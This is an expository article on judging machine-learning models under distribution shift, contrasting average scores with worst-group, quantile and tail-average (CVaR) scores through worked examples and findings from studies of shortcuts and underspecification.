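# Average and tail scores for judging machine-learning models under distribution shift

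## What an average score leaves out

A model's average score is the mean of its results over a set of test cases, with each case counting equally. Many published comparisons of models use only this number, and according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), industry leaderboards rarely break it down by group. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases on which developers trained or tested a model and the mix it receives in use. If the mix changes, the model's average can change a lot even though it makes the same mistakes on the same kinds of case.

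### Loss, average and tail

A case consists of an input, such as an X-ray image, and a label, the correct answer for that input, such as "pneumonia". The model makes a prediction from the input, and a loss measures how bad that prediction is. The loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the size of the error when the model forecasts a quantity. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest mean loss on the training data. The hope is that this mean approximates the mean loss over the whole population the data came from.

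Suppose an app predicts when a bus will arrive, and on ten journeys it is wrong by 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 37 minutes. The mean error is 6 minutes, although nine of the ten errors are smaller than that. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of the errors do not exceed, here 5 minutes. The tail consists of the errors above a chosen quantile. Above the 90% quantile there is only the 37-minute error, whose size can't be determined from the mean or the quantile alone. A tail score summarizes the errors in the tail, for instance by taking their average.

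### Four kinds of shift

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label, $p$ denotes the old probabilities and $q$ the new ones. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) groups the usual kinds of shift according to which part of the probability of a case, $p(x, y)$, changes.

A shift in the mix of subpopulations changes the share of cases that come from each group but not the distribution within each group. The old mixture $\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x,y)$ becomes $\sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(x,y)$, with new weights on the same components. For example, when a company opens an office in Glasgow, the speech recogniser on its telephone line gets a larger share of callers with Scottish accents, though no individual caller speaks differently from before.

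Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the image looks unlike anything in the training data.

Label shift changes how common each label is, $p(y)$, but the cases with each label still look the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on summer X-rays and used in winter, when more patients have the disease.

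In the remaining kind, concept shift, the relation between input and label changes from $p(y \mid x)$ to $q(y \mid x)$. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with American names for soft drinks. The correct word for the same picture of a can depends on the part of the country, so a model that learned the right answer in one region gives a wrong one in another.

Real changes usually combine these types of change, and the categories overlap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard* that people sometimes define subpopulations by the label alone, in which case a label shift is a change in the proportions of the subpopulations. The most important question when interpreting a test score is whether the new conditions bring the same kinds of case in new proportions or differ in some other way.

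### Two models with the same average

Take a test set with ten segments of equal size. They could be regions, hospitals or types of customer. Model A errs on 10% of cases in every segment. Model B errs on 2% of cases in nine segments and on 82% in the tenth. Their average error rates are:

- A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 10%
- B: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 1.8% + 8.2% = 10%

Now suppose the tenth segment grows from 10% to 40% of all cases, so the other nine share the remaining 60%. The models and their error rates within each segment stay the same.

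- A: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%
- B: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 82% = 1.2% + 32.8% = 34%

If $w$ is the share of cases in the tenth segment, B's average error is $2\% + 80\% \times w$. Each additional percentage point of cases from that segment raises B's average error by 0.8 percentage points.

| Share of cases in the tenth segment | Average error of A | Average error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
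| 10% (the test set) | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 10% | 34% |
| 100% | 10% | 82% |

The top row matters as much as the bottom one. If the tenth segment shrinks, B is the better model, and if it disappears, B is better by a factor of five. The average was right about B for one mix of segments, and someone certain that this mix will last has no reason, based on these numbers, to prefer A.

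Under right-or-wrong scoring, A and B each have a loss of 1 on a tenth of the cases and 0 on the rest, so sorting individual cases by loss cannot distinguish the two models. The difference appears only when the cases are grouped into segments.

Ordinary training does not steer away from B, because it minimises the average loss, which is the same for both. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that such training often produces models that do badly on hard cases and on minority groups. In one of their simulations, 5% of the cases followed a different rule. Training that gave extra weight to high losses lowered the 90% quantile of the loss but made the mean slightly worse.

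The example of ten equal segments also understates the problem, because a failing segment of 10% still has some weight in the average. One dataset that Yang and colleagues collected has 338,134 training X-rays, and its smallest group has 574 images, about 0.2% of the total. On a test set with the same proportions, a model could go from getting every case in that group right to getting every one wrong, and its average accuracy would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which most readers would take for noise.

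### One weighting among many

Written generally, the average is

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_g w_g L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the mean loss in segment $g$ and $w_g$ is that segment's share of the cases. A test set fixes the weights at whatever shares its collectors happened to gather. A shift in the mix puts other weights in their place and leaves every $L_g$ alone. The familiar average is thus one weighting of the segments, and people compute tail scores to find out what the unfavourable weightings would do.

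With no limit on the weights, the most unfavourable mix puts all its weight on the worst segment, because a weighted average of losses can never exceed the largest of them. Yang and colleagues use this equivalence in setting up their problem, where guarding against every possible reweighting of the groups amounts to guarding against the loss of the worst group. For B that loss is 82%, but it applies only when every case comes from the tenth segment, which few users of a model expect.

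Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead limit the weights by setting a minimum subpopulation size. They take the highest expected loss among all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share α of the data. With α at 25%, no segment's weight can more than quadruple. The worst case for B is then the mix worked out above, with 40% of cases in the tenth segment and an error rate of 34%. For A, the worst-case error rate is 10% at any α. Li and colleagues show that this worst case equals an average over the tail, and Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar link for a broader family of shifts. Because of this link, a score from one fixed test set can help assess performance under conditions that nobody has observed yet. One can also look for the smallest shift that pushes a model past a stated limit.

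Scores by segment reveal only the gaps between segments that someone has thought to separate. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested it on 22,281 images. Its overall accuracy was 87%. Across groups defined by the hospital records, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the image, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%, and it was nearly identical for men and women. They then used a clustering algorithm to form 15 groups from the model's predictions and image features, and accuracy across these groups ranged from 61% to 92%. An auditor with only the records would have seen much less variation in the model's accuracy than the clusters show.

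The 61% accuracy largely reflects how common cardiomegaly was in that group. The model called nearly every image in the group positive, catching 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly clearing only 2% of the healthy ones. When a model does this, its accuracy is close to the share of patients who have the condition. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that differences in prevalence explain part of the spread. They also report AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, which does not depend on prevalence. It was 0.67 in this group against 0.86 overall, so the model did perform worse on this group. Because the clustering used the model's own predictions, it was also more likely than a neutral grouping to put together images that the model treats alike.

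A segment's score is also an average. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026), a paper on facial recognition, points out that two groups can have equal accuracy but very different rates of false alarms and misses. A's steady 10% could hide the same kind of difference. If nearly all its errors in some segment were missed diagnoses, a winter with more disease would raise the error rate there.

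### What reweighting cannot reach

Every calculation so far reuses measured losses, so none can cover cases absent from the test set. Reweighting old data to resemble new data means multiplying each case by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this ratio is infinite for a new case that had no chance of appearing before. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. The two groups would have been easy to tell apart because of differences in age, hormones and diet that had nothing to do with the disease. No weighting of those samples could show how the test would perform on a healthy man of seventy, because the data included none. Similarly, the ten error rates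 for A and B contain no information about how either would perform on an eleventh segment.

Reweighting also cannot account for a change in the relation between input and label within a segment. If A's error rate in one segment jumps from 10% to 50% because the right answers there have changed, its average error rises to 14% even though the mix of segments is unchanged, and no tail score from the old test set would have predicted this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in this relation. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" overnight.

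Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out how to tell these cases apart after the fact. Their running example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. Let $P$ stand for West Virginia and $Q$ for Maryland. $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's expected losses in each state on people with attributes $x$, and $S$ is a distribution over the attributes that are common in both states. The rise in loss then splits exactly into three parts:

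$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the known hard cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen cases}}$$

To find $S$, they train a second classifier to guess which state a person comes from, and give the most weight to people it cannot confidently place in either state. The part for known hard cases needs only West Virginia's labels and enough information about who lives in Maryland to set the weights, so one can estimate it in advance with a reweighted test set. The other two parts contain $R_Q$, and learning $R_Q$ requires labelled cases from Maryland unless one assumes that the relation is the same in both states. Even that assumption doesn't help with people whose attributes never occurred in West Virginia.

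Changes in the relation between input and label are not rare, at least in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to census and traffic data. They found 169 pairs of populations, such as two US states, where a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. The changed relation accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of these pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). Because the figure covers only large drops, it doesn't estimate how often the relation changes in general. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

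They explain the pattern by missing variables, and one of their cases supports this. A model that predicted incomes in California fell from 81.7% accuracy there to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and the decomposition attributed 89% of that drop to a changed relation between the input variables and income. When they added a census variable for how well a person speaks English, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. People who looked alike in the original table differed in their English ability, which the table did not record, and the mix of abilities differed between the two places.

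## When the average predicts performance under shift, and when it does not

The example gave models A and B equal averages, but such pairs might be rare among real models. If the model with the higher average nearly always stays ahead after a shift, someone who only has to pick a model can use the average and skip the tail score. But the old average alone isn't enough to predict how far the chosen model's performance will fall.

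### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for relying on the average comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to the deep networks of the time. They trained each model on data from one source, tested it on held-out data from that source and on data from a changed source, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. On many of the shifts they tried, the points fell close to a straight line.

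Before fitting the line they stretched both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies has to stop somewhere, and the stretched scale has no such limit. The fitted relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \text{slope} \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + \text{offset}.$$

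With a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale and no offset, models with accuracies of 90%, 95% and 98% before the shift fall to about 81.5%, 87.5% and 92.5%. Their order stays the same.

The table gives some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy, on the stretched scale, that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is much larger, with many more classes.

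| Training data | Changed test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a second collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | a second collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
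| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues scored models on the satellite images by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, so the trend extends to at least one worst-group score. Longer training, more training data and different settings moved models along the line, not off it. If a similar line holds for the shifts a model will encounter, the best model on the ordinary test set will also be the best under those shifts.

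*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found something similar for training methods. The paper introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets that each contain several sources of data, and used it to compare nine algorithms. Most of the algorithms were designed to carry over to a new source. Ordinary training on the average loss, when carefully implemented, matched the best results on every dataset.

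Some shifts do not produce a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. One of Miller and colleagues' datasets contains slides of breast tissue, with new test data from a hospital that was absent from training and stained its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had accuracies on the new one ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The scatter remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. The linear fit was also poor when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with an R² of 0.44.

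### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues give a simple theoretical model in which the line appears. There are two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs with label $y$ form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Now let the shift multiply the centre by $a$, push it a distance $b$ in some direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $c$. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

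$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + \frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between a classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The second term therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the points move closer to the line as $d$ grows.

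That argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models. If the shift is in a direction that some of the models rely on, the second term stays large for those models and small for the others, and their accuracies before the shift don't predict this difference. Much of the disagreement about the average is about how often real shifts are of this kind.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) offers a more concrete explanation, based on a score for how confusing an image is to a trained model. The changed test sets had higher average scores than the original one, error rates rose with the score, and the larger share of confusing images was a major source of the drop in accuracy. A shift that mostly adds images that are hard for every model will lower the accuracy of all the models together. This fits an experiment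 in which Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet. Because these models had not been trained on CIFAR-10, there was no reason to expect them to do better on its original test photographs, but they still did somewhat worse on the re-collected ones.

### Accuracy and consistency in language models

A recent argument for the average comes from testing language models on rewordings of the same question. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine models with openly available weights on six datasets, from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They took 100 examples from each dataset and ran each example in 24 versions, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples in the prompt, three noise conditions and two temperatures (temperature controls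 how random the output is). They counted a model as robust on an example if all 24 answers agreed.

The share of robust examples rose with accuracy, with a regression slope of 1.05, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. High accuracy alone would not produce this much robustness if errors were independent across versions of an example. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each version would then be right on all 24 only about 48% of the time. On the film reviews, the models gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of examples, compared with the 33% to 54% expected under independence. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust once they master a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

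But their regression pools tasks and models, and most of the variation in accuracy is between tasks, with averages of 97% on the film reviews and 45% on the science questions. It is therefore good evidence that answers are stable on easy tasks, but weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on the *same* task is also the more stable one. On the film reviews, the models' accuracies were within 2 points of each other, while their consistency varied by 13 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were a point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.

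A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their result against ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, and found a dataset-level correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. But on FinQA, one of ToRR's datasets, a model with 4% accuracy had the highest robustness score. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score changes between versions of an example, so a model that fails on every version counts as robust.

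All of these perturbations keep the meaning of the question, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that their conclusions may not extend to changes of meaning, strong adversarial attacks or tool use. The study also does not cover a new population of users with different questions.

### Equal averages, different behaviour

The case against the average starts with models that have similar average scores but may not be interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same score on held-out data. Ordinary testing can't tell these models apart, so which one the developers get depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes a run's starting weights and other random steps).

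One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.3 per day both with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ and with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and about 40% in the second.

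D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image model, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger image model, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained starting point. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness. Some used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and others used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracies, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

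| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's ImageNet score had little or no correlation with its scores on the damaged images, and every confidence interval for these correlations included zero.

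These results can be reconciled with accuracy on the line. BiT scored ten points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and also did better on every stress test, so an evaluator choosing between the two designs would have been right to go by the average. But the average would have been almost no help in choosing among the fifty ResNets. A line fitted through thousands of models of very different quality can have an R² above 0.99 and still be useless for ranking models whose averages differ by a tenth of a point.

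The spread can be much larger than in the table. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on one part of HANS, a test set built to catch models that ignore sentence structure. In that part, the model must decide, for example, whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

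The models performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories in HANS. In the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

Some run-to-run variation is only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that the test error rates of 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller BERT model had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true error rates was 0.21 points. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. This noise can't explain McCoy and colleagues' result, because even with only 100 test sentences the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points.

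D'Amour and colleagues found similar but smaller effects in medicine. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different but closely correlated genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on British participants, and their rankings on British and non-British participants had a correlation of only 0.135. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease also varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

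### How a shortcut feature separates the models

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. In McCoy and colleagues' study, the likely shortcut was word overlap, where the model answers "implied" if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut produces the spread between runs.

1. In the training data, the rule based on overlap and the rule based on grammar give the same answer on almost all sentence pairs.
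2. Both rules therefore reach nearly the same training loss, and training has little reason to end at one rather than the other.
3. Chance differences, such as the order of the examples, push one run towards overlap and another towards grammar.
4. The ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so the two rules agree there too, and the runs get the same score.
5. Under a shift that makes the conflicting pairs common, the runs that learned overlap fail and the others hold up.

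A model that uses only the shortcut has an error rate of $s$, the share of cases on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If $s$ is 1% in the test set, the model has the same average score as a sound model that errs on 1% of cases for unrelated reasons. If $s$ rises to 50%, the shortcut model errs on half the cases, while the sound model still errs on 1%. The cases the shortcut gets wrong correspond to model B's tenth segment. A tail score can reveal the problem if the test set contains enough of these cases and the evaluator can identify them as a group.

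Later work on the same 100 BERT models suggests that the models that used syntax and those that relied on overlap reached different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Sometimes a shortcut helps so much on the training data that every run learns it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and describe a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph does not contain. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. In a clinic, the model is used before any doctor has marked the lesion, so the ink is missing. Retraining with new seeds would not expose the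 fault, because all the copies share it.

Researchers study the extreme case with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), colour correlates with the label in two data sources, and the correlation is reversed in a third. Standard methods were highly accurate on the first two sources but did poorly on the third. Adding another source with the usual correlation didn't help, but adding one with the reversed correlation brought the worst accuracy close to the median. A larger training set can also narrow the gap. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ordinary training on 500 coloured digits reached 69% accuracy under shift, against 82% for a model trained on grey digits. With 2,000 digits, the figures were 90% and 93%.

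Newer, larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a benchmark of questions meant to expose shortcut errors in large models that take both images and text. The best model tested answered 37.9% of them correctly. Because the questions target these errors, the score doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

### Subgroups hidden inside a label

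A shortcut can also split the cases that share a label into an easy group and a hard one. The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the images with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis. The model learned to use the tube as a cue.

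Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set have a chest tube, and that the model detects 95% of those and 50% of the rest. It then detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of all collapsed lungs, a respectable average. But it misses half the cases in patients who have just arrived and have no tube yet, and these are the patients for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in their work on medical images. D'Amour and colleagues cite that work when they note that medical images often contain traces of a doctor's earlier judgment. Breaking the score down by label would not help, since both groups of patients have the label "collapsed lung". Someone has to record which images show a tube, or look for the group by clustering, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

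### Are the benchmarks testing for this?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that so many shifts produce a neat line because most of the benchmarks contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the conditions require that the link between the shortcut and the label reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

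A calculation in the Gaussian setting above shows why a mild weakening isn't enough. The data have two independent features, each with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1 in training. The first is stable, and the second is a shortcut whose mean becomes $\rho y$ in the new conditions. Model C uses only the stable feature, so its accuracy is always $\Phi(1)$. Model D adds the two features, which is the most accurate rule for the training data, and its accuracy in the new conditions is $\Phi\big((1+\rho)/\sqrt{2}\big)$.

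| Shortcut strength ρ in the new conditions | Accuracy of C | Accuracy of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 (no relation to the label) | 84% | 76% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

On a benchmark where the shortcut keeps 80% of its strength, D loses two points and still beats C. Higher accuracy before the shift goes with higher accuracy after it, so relying on the shortcut looks like good practice. C beats D only when the shortcut has lost more than about 59% of its strength.

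Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that supplied the satellite, wildlife and tissue images in Miller and colleagues' study. Most showed accuracy on the line, and so failed the test. This weakens Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result as evidence that average-loss training handles shortcuts, because much of DomainBed may never have tested that ability. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* similarly contrasts DomainBed-style data, whose shifts are subtle and spread over many features, with ColoredMNIST and two other image datasets, whose shortcuts shift strongly.

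Salaudeen and colleagues show that the line doesn't prove shortcuts are harmless, but an audit of benchmarks can't establish how often a harmful reversal happens in practice. A dataset badly specified for studying shortcuts may still be a fair sample of the shifts people encounter. Satellite images from later years and photographs from new cameras reflect real changes, and the average did predict performance on the satellite images.

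A follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), argues that a positive trend between accuracy before and after a shift can result from pooling unlike cases in one test set. Its search method, OODSelect, looks for subsets of the changed data where the trend does not hold. In widely used benchmarks it found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy before the shift had *lower* accuracy after it. A search for exceptions will tend to find some, so their existence alone proves little. The size of the subsets is harder to dismiss, as is the finding that the cases within a subset have recognisable content in common.

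### Telling which situation applies

An evaluator who has scores for several models on some earlier shift, such as last year's data or a second hospital, can draw Miller and colleagues' plot directly. They think that if one shift shows a line, it is reasonable to expect similar shifts to show one too. The R² of the whole plot can mislead if it includes weak models that nobody would use. A better check compares the gap between the candidates with the scatter around the line. If two candidates differ by one point and models typically lie three points off the line, their averages are not enough to choose between them. Plotting recognisable parts of the changed data separately guards against the pooling problem.

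The relationship between average accuracy and accuracy under shift can also depend on how the models were trained. In the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models with the same average could have different accuracies on the new cameras. Comparing averages is safer among models that learned from the same data.

Developers can detect underspecification by training the same model several times and running a stress test on each copy. D'Amour and colleagues used ten copies for their medical models. To check whether the spread in accuracy between copies could be noise, they shuffled the group labels among the test images and measured how much accuracy varied across these random groups. For a model that classifies skin conditions, the variation between copies on one skin type was larger than shuffling would usually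 produce (p = 0.03), while on another it was consistent with noise (p = 0.29). They describe these tests as exploratory, and a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when several groups are tested.

Retraining won't reveal a shortcut that every copy of the model has learned, so the evaluator also has to examine how the data were produced. Ink marks and chest tubes both resulted from a diagnosis that the model was supposed to make. Any input feature that results from the label, or from the person who assigned it, is suspect if it will be missing when the model is used. One direct check is to remove the information that the task requires and see whether the model is still accurate. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies this check to models that rate answers to questions about images. Without the images, models could still reach high accuracy on familiar data from the text alone, but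 the same text-only cues failed on data from other sources. The evaluator can also change only the suspect feature, for instance by editing the tube out of an X-ray, and see whether the prediction changes.

Prompt wording is the easiest shift to test, because an evaluator can reword existing prompts without collecting new cases. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results suggest that on tasks where a language model is nearly always right, its answers will mostly stay the same when the prompts are reworded. Testing reworded prompts is still worthwhile when the candidate models have similar accuracy, as the two gpt-oss models show.

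Evaluators often have only one model and no data from changed conditions, so they cannot plot a line. They can still retrain the model, inspect the inputs for shortcuts, and use the old test set to work out how the score would change with a less favourable mix of the same cases.

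## Choosing the unit and computing a tail score

A tail score summarises the worst part of a sorted list of losses, so the evaluator first has to choose the unit that each loss belongs to. The same test results can be listed by case, hospital or age group, and the meaning of the score depends on which unit the evaluator picks.

| Unit | Loss of one unit | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single case | 0 or 1, or the size of the error | How bad are the worst individual results? |
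| Named group | mean loss in the group | Does the model fail any group on this list? |
| Subpopulation defined by attributes | expected loss for cases with those attributes | How high could the average loss go if the mix of attributes changed? |
| Site or environment | mean loss at the site | How badly could the model do at a new site similar to these? |
| Training run | score of that copy of the model | How bad a model could retraining produce? |

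Named groups are the simplest choice if the test set records them. But Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that groups can be hard to define and may lack labels. An evaluator who uses attributes such as age, region or device type doesn't need a list of groups. The tail then covers every sufficiently large subpopulation that these attributes can describe, including combinations nobody thought to check. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied considerably between groups defined by both age and race, but separate breakdowns by age and by race did not show this.

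Sites are different because the evaluator usually cares about hospitals or cameras outside the test set and uses the tested ones as a sample.

### Worst group, quantile and tail average

Let unit $u$ have loss $L_u$ and make up a share $w_u$ of the total. The worst-group score is the largest loss among a fixed list of groups, $\max_u L_u$, however small the group with that loss is.

The other two scores need a tail share α, the fraction of units, worst first, that the evaluator wants to look at. The $(1-\alpha)$ quantile is the smallest value that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the units do not exceed:

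$$\text{quantile}_{1-\alpha} = \inf\{t : P(L \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

In finance this is the value at risk. The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean loss over the worst α share. For a finite list of units, Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes it as a choice of new weights $v_u$ under a cap:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_v \Big\{ \sum_u v_u L_u \;:\; \sum_u v_u = 1,\;\; 0 \le v_u \le w_u/\alpha \Big\}.$$

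To compute it, start with the worst unit and give each unit its maximum weight, $w_u/\alpha$, until the weights add up to 1. The last unit gets whatever weight is left.

Model A has an error rate of 10% in every one of the ten equal segments, while model B has 2% in nine and 82% in the tenth. For the worst 10% of segments, the cap on each segment's weight is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so all the weight goes to the worst segment and the tail average is 10% for A and 82% for B. For the worst 20%, the cap is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so B's tail average is 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 2% = 42%, and A's is still 10%.

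| Tail share α | Tail average of A | Tail average of B | (1 − α) quantile of A | (1 − α) quantile of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 42% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 82% | 10% | 82% |

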